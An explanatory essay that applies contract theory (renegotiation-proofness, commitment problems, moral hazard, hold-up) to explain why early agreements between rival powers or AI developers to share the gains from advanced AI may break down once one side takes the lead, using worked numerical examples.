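# Renegotiation-Proofness and the Unraveling of Early AI Sharing Deals Once a Leader Emerges

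## Early AI sharing deals and what changes when a leader emerges

In an early sharing deal, rivals agree on how to divide the gains from advanced AI before any of them knows who will lead. The rivals can be states, companies or coalitions of either. While the race is open, each fears ending up with almost nothing, so a promised share can look better than a gamble on the whole. Once one rival pulls ahead, it is called the leader, and a rival that has fallen behind and now depends on the deal is called the trailing party. The leader can then do better by dropping the deal or demanding new terms, and the trailing party has little left to bargain with.

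Economists, game theorists, and political scientists all ask which promises survive a shift in power among the parties, whether in contracts between firms, repeated dealings, or treaties between states whose relative strength changes. Terms are renegotiation-proof if the parties will never all want to replace them, whatever happens later. This condition is hard to meet, and it doesn't guarantee that the deal will hold, because a leader may simply stop honoring it.

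### Two powers and 10,000 units

Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work.) The United States and China are approaching an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research enough to fit decades of technological progress into a few years. Each has 10 units of resources. Both believe that without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals, and that each has a 50 percent chance of gaining it. The winner will control 10,000 units, and the loser will be left with 1.

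Moorhouse assumes that each power values resources by their order of magnitude, so that utility is the base-10 logarithm of units. Going from 1 unit to 10 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Without a deal, each side's expected utility is

0.5 × log10(10,000) + 0.5 × log10(1) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

If they agree on 5,000 units each, whoever wins, each side gets

log10(5,000) ≈ 3.70.

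A utility of 2 corresponds to a guaranteed 100 units, so the gamble is worth only 100 units to each power, one-fiftieth of what the even split gives it. A party's outside option is what it gets without an agreement, and it sets the party's bargaining power because no party accepts less. Here the two outside options add up to 200 units. The remaining 9,800 units are the surplus, which is what the parties gain together by agreeing. At even odds, any split from 1–99 to 99–1 leaves both at least as well off as they would be in the race.

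All of that gain comes from risk aversion. In plain units, the race is worth 5,000.5 on average, slightly more than the even split, so a power that valued the ten-thousandth unit as highly as the first would have no reason to sign the deal. Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption about governments, but the even split is still better than the race under square-root utility, a milder form of risk aversion that Moorhouse uses in a smaller example. With the square root, the race is worth 50.5 and the even split 70.7.

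He also assumes that the two powers agree on the odds, but rivals in a race tend to be optimistic about themselves. With these numbers, the deal can survive a lot of optimism. A power accepts an even split as long as it puts its own chance of winning below about 92.5 percent, so two powers that were each 90 percent sure of winning would still sign. At 95 percent each they would not, because each would want at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units.

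### Early or never

The surplus is largest when nobody knows who will win, and it shrinks as the odds lengthen. The smallest amounts each side would accept, with the surplus left over, are these (computed from Moorhouse's formulas and rounded):

| Chance that the favourite wins | Favourite's minimum (units) | Other side's minimum (units) | Surplus (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
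| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

When the favourite has a 99 percent chance of winning, a deal is still barely possible, but overwhelmingly on the favourite's terms. Once the winner is certain, the parties have nothing left to trade. Moorhouse concludes that we make such deals "early, or never", just as a homeowner can buy insurance only before the lightning strikes.

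His argument for making a deal quickly holds even when one side is ahead. Let *p* be the shared estimate of the probability that one side will win. If both sides expected *p* to rise tomorrow, they would already have raised it today, so the best forecast of tomorrow's *p* is today's (*p* is a martingale). The surplus, 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1−*p*)), is a concave function of *p*, so a move towards certainty reduces it by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Suppose the favourite's estimated chance of winning is 90 percent, which gives a surplus of 6,020, and news is equally likely to raise that estimate to 99 percent or lower it to 81 percent. The surplus becomes 880 or about 8,260, which averages 4,570. Waiting therefore lowers the expected surplus by about 1,450 units.

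Moorhouse finds that, for a fixed division of the surplus, the underdog wants to agree on terms now, while the favourite has reason to wait because its leverage will probably grow. But the underdog can offer the favourite a larger share, drawn from the surplus that delay would destroy, and both then prefer to sign now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had already made this argument more briefly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, as one answer to people who would leave such questions to a future superintelligence. They suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins, because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more to a party than a 20 percent chance of all of it. In the running example, the guaranteed share is worth 3.30 and the gamble 0.80. They add that once superintelligence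 exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share. They see the same problem within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but agreement will get harder as it becomes clear who might be able to do it.

### After the lead is known

Economists call the time before an uncertainty is resolved *ex ante* and the time after it *ex post*. Here, the uncertainty is who will lead in AI. The deal's terms can be the same at both times even though the parties' interests in them have changed.

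Suppose the two powers signed the even split and the United States then gained the decisive advantage. Its outside option rises from a gamble worth 100 units to a sure 10,000, while China's falls from 100 units to 1. If the United States breaks the deal, it gains 5,000 units and its utility rises from 3.70 to 4. China loses 4,999 units and its utility falls from 3.70 to 0.

Before a power knows whether it will lead, it faces equal chances of gaining 0.30 and losing 3.70 if the promise is broken, so it would want the promise kept. Once it knows it is the leader, it has only the 0.30 gain to consider. That gain is small, but nothing in the example offsets it.

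A deal is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it at every moment without an outside enforcer. If breaking the even split merely restarts the race, a power with a 70 or 80 percent chance of winning will keep the split, for the same reason that it would have signed it. It prefers to break the deal only when its chance of winning exceeds 92.5 percent. The agreement will therefore look healthy until one power is nearly certain to win, and then it will fail.

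Moorhouse writes that states normally keep agreements partly to protect their reputation and avoid sanctions, but that these threats stop mattering to a power that can win everything by reneging. He discusses several devices that might still bind the leader, from staged growth to AI systems that enforce the terms, and concludes that he is "fairly unsure" but "more hopeful than not". Of the early deals he considers, he thinks those between major powers are the most promising and the least tractable. A reader of the shorter newsletter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, commented more bluntly that history is full of stronger parties breaking deals they had made earlier.

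MacAskill and Moorhouse also hedge, saying only that the two powers could make a binding agreement "in principle at least". They note that countries often fail to reach agreements they would all like, such as a reliable ban on biological weapons, because someone cannot credibly commit. This is a commitment problem, in which one party cannot bind its future, stronger self. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help, through better monitoring and new ways to enforce treaties. But the powers must sign before the intelligence explosion gets far, and these tools mostly arrive during it. Moorhouse concedes that whatever enforcement an early deal relies on will be relatively untested.

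Companies and individuals, unlike great powers, can turn to courts, but courts may help less than one would expect. Moorhouse notes that in most common-law countries a person generally cannot assign income expected from a contract that does not yet exist. That rule could keep courts from enforcing a promise to hand over part of a future AI windfall.

Moorhouse remarks that a deal does not have to be certain to work, and the running example supports this. For a power that will certainly keep its word if it leads, and that gives its rival only a probability *q* of doing the same, signing is worth 0.5 × 3.70 × (1 + *q*). This exceeds the 2 it gets from racing once *q* passes roughly 8 percent, so a power can gain from signing even if it has little trust in its rival. But this calculation leaves out what the power does after signing. If it slows its own programme because it counts on the 5,000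 units, its chance of leading falls below 50 percent, and a broken promise leaves it worse off than if it had never signed.

### Three ways a deal unravels

Renegotiation means replacing the agreed terms with new ones that every party accepts. Breach means failing to perform the agreed terms without the other side's consent. People often treat the two as the same when they talk about broken promises, but they need different remedies.

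If a court would enforce China's claim to 5,000 units, the even split is safe from renegotiation. The total is fixed, so any new division that favours the leader hurts the trailing party, which would refuse it. Both sides might agree to new terms if the original ones waste something once a leader emerges. Suppose the powers had instead agreed to hold back their best systems so that neither gained from being ahead, and that this cut the total to 6,000 units, 3,000 each. Once the United States leads, both sides would be better off lifting the ban, with 6,000 units going to the United States and 4,000 to China. But each power can foresee this bargain from the start and knows the leader will get 2,000 units more, so the ban no longer discourages the race. Contract economists handle such cases with the renegotiation-proofness principle, which lets them treat foreseeable changes as if the parties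 had written them into the original contract.

A leader can also refuse to perform when nobody can force it to. In the running example, the United States keeps the 10,000 units. This may not look like a breach from outside. The leader might offer 100 units under a revised agreement, and the trailing party would sign because its alternative is 1, so on paper both have consented. Whether the revision amounts to a breach depends on what the trailing party would have received by rejecting it, which is 5,000 units with a working enforcer and 1 without. A party that expects its rival to do this may also act before the rival grows strong, including by force.

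Whether an enforcer can work depends partly on whether the relevant facts are verifiable, meaning that someone can prove them to a court or other enforcer. Chinese engineers might be quite sure that an American laboratory is training a model at a hidden site but have no evidence to show an arbitrator. Moorhouse worries about something similar, that a power might secretly amass the key technologies for breaking away.

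Without a court to enforce a deal, the parties can threaten each other, but a threat can lose its credibility when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose the trailing party could destroy computing centres on both sides, leaving the leader with 100 units and itself with a tenth of a unit. The leader gets 5,000 units by keeping the deal, so it would keep the deal if it expected a strike. But if it breaks the deal and offers the trailing party 1,000 units to call off the strike, the leader keeps 9,000 and both are better off than after a strike. A leader that expects the trailing party to accept will therefore break the deal. Moorhouse has the same weakness in mind when he suggests AI systems that would retaliate "even when retaliation would no longer make sense".

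A stronger court would stop a leader from refusing to honor the deal, but it would not prevent the two sides from rewriting its terms if both wanted to, since neither would sue.

### Sharing commitments at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, neither rival AI developers nor the US and Chinese governments had announced a deal to divide the proceeds of advanced AI. The agreements that exist concern safety. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is one page long and sets no penalties or deadlines, according to Wprost's Polish report on the signing, *„Unites States”. Wpadka w porozumieniu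 Trumpa o superinteligencji*. According to an Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make safety measures of this kind compulsory, and OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Neither proposal would give a trailing company a share of the proceeds.

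In September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both countries' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". In November, the two presidents added an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said this would not change the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same week, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

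The closest thing to a promise between rivals was in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which raised the possibility of supporting a competitor that came closer to AGI first. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yeni İlkelerini Açıkladı*, a Turkish comparison of the charter with the principles OpenAI published in April 2026, notes that the newer text contains no such clear offer.

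## Renegotiation when a court would enforce the original deal

Suppose a court enforces the signed terms of an early sharing deal against any party that breaks them, however far ahead that party is, and recognises new terms only if every party agrees to them. Great powers have no such court and companies have only an imperfect one, but assuming one exists means that any remaining failure must come from renegotiation.

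If a court would enforce the original deal, the even split of 10,000 units between the United States and China is safe from renegotiation once the United States has won, because China would refuse any smaller share. The split is also safe while the race is open. Each power is sure of 5,000 units, and because both dislike risk, no gamble could leave both better off.

An uneven split is more vulnerable to renegotiation. If the deal gives the winner 8,000 units and the loser 2,000, no change can benefit both once the winner is known. But while the odds are even, a power with logarithmic utility values the deal the same as a guaranteed 4,000 units, so both would swap it for a guaranteed 5,000 each. If they chose the uneven split to keep both powers working hard, the swap removes that incentive.

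If the deal also caps how much the leader may use its most advanced systems, that term wastes value after the race. Once the United States leads, the cap lowers its payoff by 3,000 units and raises China's by 500. The United States offers China 1,750 units to remove the cap, which leaves each 1,250 units better off. Any payment between 500 and 3,000 units would leave both better off. The court does not object, because both countries have signed the change, as Microsoft and OpenAI both signed the amendments to their partnership.

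If the ceiling was meant to keep dangerous systems out of use, renegotiating it away removes that protection whatever the price. If it was meant to make winning less attractive, so that neither power would rush, the price matters. At 1,750 units, both sides gain equally, and the gap between winner and loser is the same as it would have been under the ceiling. At 500, which a leader with most of the bargaining power might obtain, the United States keeps 2,500 units more than the two powers intended and China gets nothing extra, which restores the incentive to rush.

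Only the signatories' losses count in this bargain. If twenty other states had also signed, each valuing the ceiling at 150 units, the United States would have to compensate signatories for losses of 3,500 units to recover 3,000, so it would leave the ceiling in place.

### The renegotiation-proofness principle

Contract theorists analyze this kind of renegotiation using the principle that whatever the parties can achieve with a contract they will later renegotiate, they can also achieve with one they will never want to renegotiate.

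The proof starts with any contract the parties might sign. For each situation that could arise, they can work out in advance what terms they would renegotiate to, and write those terms into a new contract from the start. The new contract leads to the same result as the old one in every situation, so it gives the parties the same incentives beforehand. They will not renegotiate it, because they would already have made any change that everyone preferred when renegotiating the old contract.

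In the example, the leader will pay 1,750 units to have the ceiling removed, so the original deal has the same result as a deal with no ceiling and a payment of 1,750 units, which the powers could have written at the start. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, conclude that if parties can write complete contracts, the option to renegotiate can only hurt them. Any change that would help could have gone into the original contract, and the option also allows changes that they would have preferred to rule out.

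The argument assumes that the parties can foresee each situation, that a court can verify which one has arisen, and that they bargain until no joint gain remains. An early AI deal fits the first two assumptions poorly because the parties do not know what the technology will do. They may need to revise a simple contract as they learn. In *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, Schmitz (2005) grants that renegotiation helps in such cases, but adds that parties who expect to need it have no reason to forbid it. The difficulty arises when parties would like to forbid renegotiation but cannot.

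Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a school test. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everyone would be happier if she cancelled it. But pupils who expect her to cancel won't study. The parties' interests changed because something irreversible happened, and interests can change in much the same way when new information arrives.

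### Safety work that the partners cannot see

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, studied the irreversible case. In their model, a risk-neutral principal pays a risk-averse agent for effort that the principal cannot observe. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, restate the model with two effort levels and two outcomes, and their formulas make it easy to work out a numerical example in which the effort is safety work.

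Suppose the agent is a leading AI developer and the principal is a large fund through which its partners hold the rest of the proceeds. The AI yields 10,000 units without an accident and 2,000 with one. Careful safety work gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding an accident, and careless work gives 50 percent. The developer's utility is the square root of the units it receives, and careful work lowers that utility by 20 points. The developer could earn 2,500 units (50 points) elsewhere.

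If the fund could see the work, it would pay a flat 4,900 units for it, since √4,900 − 20 = 50. Because it cannot see the work, it must make the pay depend on the outcome. The cheapest contract that works is 5,625 units without an accident and 625 with one. The developer then gets

with the work: 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 − 20 = 50,

without it: 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 25 = 50.

The developer is indifferent between doing the safety work and skipping it, so a slightly larger reward for the good outcome would make it prefer the work. The fund expects to pay 5,125 units, 225 more than the flat fee, because it has to compensate the developer for the risk. The fund still averages 4,075 units, compared with 3,500 if it paid for no safety work.

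Then the developer does the work, and months pass before anyone learns whether there will be an accident. If the fund is confident that the developer did its job, the developer's risk no longer serves a purpose. The developer would trade its uncertain claim for any sure payment above 4,900 units, and the fund would pay anything below 5,125. They settle on 5,000, which leaves both better off.

A developer that expects this offer will skip the work, because it will collect 5,000 units either way. That payment is worth 70.7 points if it has done nothing and 50.7 if it has been careful. The fund knows the developer has no reason to be careful. It will not pay 5,000 units for a careless developer's claim, which costs it only 3,125 on average.

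Fudenberg and Tirole show that under these conditions the fund cannot ensure that the developer does the work. In equilibrium the developer randomises between doing the work and not, and the contract offers a choice between risky pay, which suits a developer that did the work, and safe pay, which suits one that did not. In the example, the safe option is a flat 2,500 units. If the fund tries to reduce the risk for careful developers, careless ones will find the new terms attractive too, so it must pay them more to stay with the safe option. At the margin, narrowing the utility gap between the two outcomes by one point saves the fund 9 units on a careful developer and costs it 40 on a careless one. The fund will therefore leave the contract alone only if the probability that the developer was careful is at most 40/49, or about 82 percent.

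This lowers the fund's average return only slightly, from 4,075 to about 3,970 units. But it raises the chance of an accident from 10 to about 17 percent, and people outside the contract bear part of that risk.

The result depends on who proposes the new terms. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that with a single round of renegotiation, Fudenberg and Tirole's answer holds when the principal makes the offer, but Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995) found that the original contract can survive when the agent makes it. This makes sense because a developer that asks to exchange its risky claim for a sure sum gives the fund reason to suspect that it skipped the work. This slightly favors sharing deals, since a leader that wants new terms will often have to ask for them.

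The risk of renegotiation also depends on how long the outcome stays unknown. After an accident, or once everyone is sure there will be none, the parties have only a fixed sum to divide, and the contract is as safe from renegotiation as the even split. It is vulnerable in the interval between the effort and the result. That interval may be a few years for a faulty drug, but nobody knows how long it is for a subtly misaligned AI system.

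### Information that arrives later

Dewatripont and Maskin's main model concerns information that arrives during the contract. A risk-averse firm insures itself against bad times, but only the firm knows how profitable it is. To stop a prosperous firm from claiming the insurance, the contract requires a claimant to employ fewer workers than would be efficient, which hurts a prosperous firm more than a struggling one. The firm's employment in the first period reveals its true condition. The low employment required in the second period then has no benefit, so both sides want to drop the requirement. But a prosperous firm that expects this has more to gain from posing as a struggling one.

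An early sharing deal could include similar insurance. For example, before any developer knows how good its systems will be, all of them could agree that a fund will pay 1,000 units to any whose systems turn out to be poor. Nobody else can judge a developer's systems, so the fund pays only developers that leave their data centres idle for two years. Each idle year costs a developer with poor systems 100 units and one with good systems 600. A developer with good systems would therefore lose 1,200 units to collect 1,000, so only developers with poor systems apply.

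After the first year, the fund knows that any developer still idle must have poor systems. A second idle year would waste 100 units, so the developer pays the fund 50 units for permission to restart. Developers with good systems can predict this. One idle year and the fee cost them 650 units, so they now gain by cheating. To prevent this, the fund would have to cut the payment to 650 units, and developers in trouble would get much less insurance than they wanted.

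Dewatripont and Maskin describe several partial remedies. One is to reveal information more slowly. In their model, a prosperous firm sometimes behaves like a struggling one in the first period, and the insurer, unsure which it faces, finds it more expensive to lift the requirement. Making decisions hard to reverse also helps. If a developer could idle its data centres only in a way that takes two years to undo, there would be nothing left to renegotiate after the first year. In some cases, for instance when the firm is extremely averse to risk, the parties do better if the insurer cannot observe the first-period decision, so they may choose not to set up a monitoring system.

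This last finding complicates the hope that advanced AI will make agreements easier by improving monitoring. Monitoring does help against breach, but a party that learns something early can also use that information to release the other side from a burdensome obligation that both had good reason to accept.

Delay has an effect similar to rigidity. In *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) consider a seller and a buyer who will both learn what a good is worth to each of them but cannot prove it to a court. If the two can always renegotiate an inefficient outcome without loss, the only renegotiation-proof contract has a constant price. But renegotiation takes time that cannot be recovered. The paper therefore requires only that no outcome available one period later be better for both, and a wide range of prices that vary with the two valuations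 meets this requirement. In the safety example, if the parties learned about accidents within two months but needed three to agree on new terms, the fund could not make its damaging offer in time. A delay of months does little to protect a ceiling on AI use that is meant to last for years.

### Promises to outsiders

If the parties to a deal can always release each other, one of them might make its promise to a third party instead. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studies this using the example of an established firm that wants to keep a rival out of its market. The firm promises its workers high severance pay. Firing them would then be so expensive that the firm would keep producing at full volume after a rival entered, so the rival, expecting low prices, stays away. But if the rival enters anyway and cannot easily leave, the firm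 and its workers would both gain by cancelling the severance terms and cutting output. Dewatripont finds that the contract therefore does not deter entry when everyone has the same information. It has some deterrent effect when the firm or its workers know something the other does not, because they may then be unable to agree on the cuts.

A leader could attempt the same thing with its AI ceiling. Suppose the United States promises its main chip supplier 4,000 units if it ever exceeds the limit. Keeping the ceiling costs only 3,000, so the promise would deter a breach if it stayed in force. But the supplier receives nothing as long as the United States respects the ceiling, so it will agree to cancel the promise for 200 units. China is not a party to the promise and cannot block the cancellation. China is better protected if it holds the promise itself, because the United States must then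 at least compensate it.

Dewatripont and Maskin find the same weakness in a scheme designed to block renegotiation directly, in which two parties agree to forfeit a large sum to an outsider if they ever change their contract. When the contract requires something wasteful, the parties can pay the outsider a small part of what they would save by changing it, in return for waiving the forfeit. The outsider gets nothing if the contract stays the same, and so gains by accepting, however large the forfeit. Only an outsider who refuses bribes can hold the parties to their contract, and Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market might develop for people with a reputation for refusing.

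They also describe an arrangement that relies less on anyone's character, which is to spread credit among many lenders. Some projects need a dollar of credit in each of two periods and pay back between one and two dollars at the end. Such a project loses money overall, but once a lender has spent the first dollar, it is worth spending the second, so the lender cannot credibly threaten to stop. If the first lender has no money left, the borrower has to persuade a new one, which knows less about the project and has less to gain from rescuing it. Spreading credit therefore discourages bad projects, though it also discourages good ones that take a long time to pay off. By this logic, if a group of states threatened to stop funding a joint AI project that missed its safety targets, the threat would be more believable if the next round of money had to come from someone else.

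### Clauses that forbid renegotiation

Parties cannot reliably prevent renegotiation by writing into the contract that nobody may change it, because courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration* (New York, 1919), Justice Cardozo wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other". Attar and colleagues explain the refusal as a defence of freedom of contract, since people who are free to make an agreement are also free to replace it.

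A court could enforce the clause by treating the new contract as void, without having to police the parties. China could then accept 1,750 units for lifting the ceiling and later sue to have it restored. A leader that expected this would not pay unless it could pay in small instalments and stop as soon as China went to court.

Schmitz describes a disagreement among economists and lawyers about whether courts should change their practice. Christine Jolls has argued that contract law should let people commit not to renegotiate, and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that this should be possible in an ideal world. Oliver Hart and John Moore doubt that such a reform is worthwhile, since it would be expensive to administer and people do not foresee everything. Kevin Davis sees some wisdom in limiting people's freedom to restrict their own future choices.

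Schmitz adds a reason for caution that applies even to fully rational parties. In his model, a principal hires an agent with no money for two successive jobs. In his worked example, a job succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if it does not. Hard work costs the agent 1, and a success is worth 6 to the principal. For a single job, the principal must offer a bonus of 2.5 for success.

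With two jobs the principal can save money with a threat. If the first job fails, it will offer no bonus on the second. The agent will then work hard on the first job partly to earn a well-paid second one, and the principal can cut the first bonus to 1.5. But after a failure the principal would rather offer the bonus after all, since it expects to earn 2.8 from the second job with the bonus and 2.4 without it. The agent is happy to agree. The threat is therefore empty unless a court will enforce a clause that forbids the change. The expected payoffs, computed from Schmitz's formulas, are:

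| | Clause enforceable | Clause unenforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 6.32 | 5.60 |
| Agent | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | 7.32 | 7.60 |

Enforcing the clause helps the principal at the agent's expense, and the total falls. But Schmitz also shows that enforcement can raise the total. Suppose the principal could earn 6 working alone on something else. If courts do not enforce the clause, the principal will choose that over the 5.60 from hiring the agent, and the agent will get nothing. If courts do enforce it, the principal will hire the agent, and the total will rise from 6 to 7.32.

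The case against enforcing a ban on renegotiation depends on the agent being poor. Schmitz points out that an agent with enough wealth could pay for better terms at the start, so the parties would write whatever contract created the most value, and restricting their choice could not help. Two great powers that sign before either leads are close to that position, so enforcing their ban would probably do them little harm. A small laboratory that signs with a much larger partner is closer to Schmitz's poor agent, and might later benefit if the courts let it accept a better offer.

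### A secret coin flip

In *Mediated Renegotiation* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper numbered in the 2024 series, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz claim that parties can have the full benefit of commitment without such a clause. Their device allows renegotiation but makes attempting it expensive. They replaced the paper in 2026 with *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*.

In the safety example, the original contract would let the developer send one private message to a computer program after receiving an offer and before answering it. If the message is "no offer", the old terms apply, which are 5,625 units without an accident and 625 with one. If the message is "offer", the program flips a fair coin and shows the result only to the developer. On heads the terms worsen to 3,025 and 25 units, and on tails they improve to 9,025 and 2,025.

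If the fund now offers a sure 5,000 units, the developer reports the offer and looks at the coin. On heads, its contract is worth only as much as a sure 2,500, so it accepts. On tails, its contract is worth a sure 8,100, so it declines, and the fund pays 8,325 units on average. Across both results, the fund pays about 6,660 units, compared with 5,125 if it had made no offer. Even if it offers only 2,500 units, the least the developer would accept on heads, it pays about 5,410. So the fund makes no offer, and the developer, expecting none, does the safety work every time without needing the coin.

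The punishment works because the developer dislikes risk. The gamble leaves the developer's expected utility unchanged but costs the fund an extra 400 units on average. The developer then rejects the fund's offer in exactly the cases where the fund would most like it to accept.

Secrecy matters as much, because a fund that could see the message could aim its offer only at developers that had not reported one. Yet a court must be able to see both the message and the coin when payment falls due. Attar and colleagues therefore have the developer publish a cryptographically scrambled version of its message on a blockchain and unscramble it later. Existing blockchain programs cannot send private signals, so their design uses a public coin and gives the developer a third message, which lets it secretly choose which face is the lucky one. They include working code. The 2025 version also relied on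 the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a party's chance to seek advice before it signs new terms.

They say this requires no trusted intermediary, but it still requires a court. Somebody has to report whether there was an accident, and Attar and colleagues accept that only the threat of legal punishment ensures a truthful report. In the 2025 paper they also note that the parties can in effect cancel a blockchain contract by emptying the accounts it pays from. To prevent that, the fund would have to lock up all 9,025 units in advance, although it expects to pay 5,125.

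The fund can also leave the old contract in place and propose a side agreement that takes effect only if the old contract pays its ordinary terms. The developer would return 625 units if there is no accident and receive 4,375 if there is one, ending up with 5,000 either way. It would then have every reason to report "no offer". Attar and colleagues acknowledge that such offers defeat their basic design. They sketch a modified contract that pays a flat sum after an accident, so that the message cannot be inferred from the payment, but the formal analysis is available only from them on request. Their extension to cases in which the agent makes the offer, which is more likely when the agent is the leader, is also available only on request.

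This method has even more trouble with the ceiling on AI use, because neither side is hiding anything. Suppose that both sides count units at face value and that a coin flip decides which side pays the other 3,000 units. The leader can offer to lift the ceiling and accept 2,400 units from the trailing party in place of the coin payment. On heads the trailing party accepts, because it would otherwise owe 3,000 and keep a ceiling worth only 500 to it. On tails it declines, and the leader pays 3,000 and remains under the ceiling. The leader loses 1,800 units on average, compared with 3,000 if it left the ceiling in place, so it will make the offer and the ceiling will disappear half of the time.

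## Hold-up: losing bargaining power by investing or holding back first

A party to an early sharing deal may have to supply computing power, money or data to a shared project, or slow its own AI programme, years before it receives its share of the proceeds. Once it has done so, it cannot recover what it gave up, and the side that benefits can bargain for more of the value as though the contribution had been free. Economists call this hold-up. A party that expects it will not contribute, so the deal can fail without anyone breaking a promise.

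### A seller, a buyer and a price of 15

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, studied hold-up with a simple game. A seller has one unit, which is worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. Before the sale, the seller can spend 8 to adapt the unit to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to 22. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but a court can't verify it, so the two can't write a contract that pays for adaptation as such. Adapting adds 12 in value, so it makes them 4 better off in total.

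Economists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out what a party that cares only about its own money would do at the last move, then do the same for the move before.

Without a contract, the seller moves last by accepting or refusing the buyer's price. If it refuses, it keeps a worthless unit, so it accepts any positive price and the buyer offers 1. The seller therefore gains 1 if it left the unit alone and loses 7 if it adapted it, so it does not adapt. Even if the two always split the unit's value equally, adapting would raise the seller's price only from 5 to 11, and the extra 6 would not cover the cost of 8. The seller would need more than two-thirds of the value for adapting to pay.

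A fixed price does worse. When the sale takes place at 15 whatever the seller does, the seller keeps 15 if it does nothing and 7 if it adapts, so it does nothing. The buyer foresees paying 15 for a unit worth 10 and refuses to sign, so no trade takes place.

It works better to give the buyer an option to buy at 15 after seeing the unit, with no sale ever possible if it declines. The buyer will pay 15 for something worth 22 but not for something worth 10, so the seller must adapt to get the sale, and earns 7. Any price between 10 and 22 has this effect. At 15 the buyer keeps 7, less than the 9 it would get with no contract. At 11 the option protects the seller just as well, and both do better than with no contract, with the seller earning 3 and the buyer 11.

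Now suppose the buyer can decline the option and then propose its own price. Buying at 15 would leave the buyer with 7, while an offer of 1, which the seller will accept, leaves it with 21. The seller is therefore in the same position as without a contract and does not adapt.

The two options differ only in the ban on any later sale, which both parties would want to cancel once the buyer has declined. Since courts generally refuse to enforce bans on renegotiation, an option written as firm may well be renegotiable.

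### Which investments a contract can protect

Oliver Hart and John Moore set out the standard theory of hold-up in 1988. In their model, as summarised in Kultti's *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2* (2005), a buyer and a seller depend on each other once they have chosen to deal, and each makes investments that the other can observe but a court cannot verify. Hart and Moore also assume that a court cannot tell who is to blame if no trade takes place, so either side can refuse to trade and ask for a better price. Because neither expects to keep the full benefit of its investment, both invest too little.

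Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) got the opposite result by assuming that a court can verify whether the seller delivered. A simple contract that gives the seller the right to deliver or not, with a payment fixed for each case, then leads both sides to invest efficiently. Suppose the unit is always worth 22 to the buyer, and the seller can spend 8 on equipment that cuts its cost of making the unit from 14 to 2. Without a contract, the buyer offers only enough to cover the production cost, so a seller that invests loses its 8. With the right to deliver at a price of 15, the seller earns 5 if it invests and 1 if it does not. The buyer can still ask for a lower price, but the seller has no reason to agree.

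Ordinary legal remedies can give similar protection. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) compared two of them for a fixed-price contract that the parties are free to renegotiate. Under expectation damages, a party may walk away if it pays the other what the other would have earned from performance. Under specific performance, either party can insist on the terms as written. Both remedies give the investor a minimum payoff in the renegotiation that does not depend on the other side's goodwill.

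Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, went further and used the contract to shape the renegotiation itself. The contract sets the terms that apply if talks break down and gives one party all the bargaining power. Aghion and colleagues suggest assigning that power through a penalty for delay, or through a deposit that one side gets back without interest, so that delay costs that side money. If such a clause let the seller in Hoppe and Schmitz's game name the price, the seller could ask for nearly the whole 22 after adapting, so it would be willing to spend the 8 to adapt.

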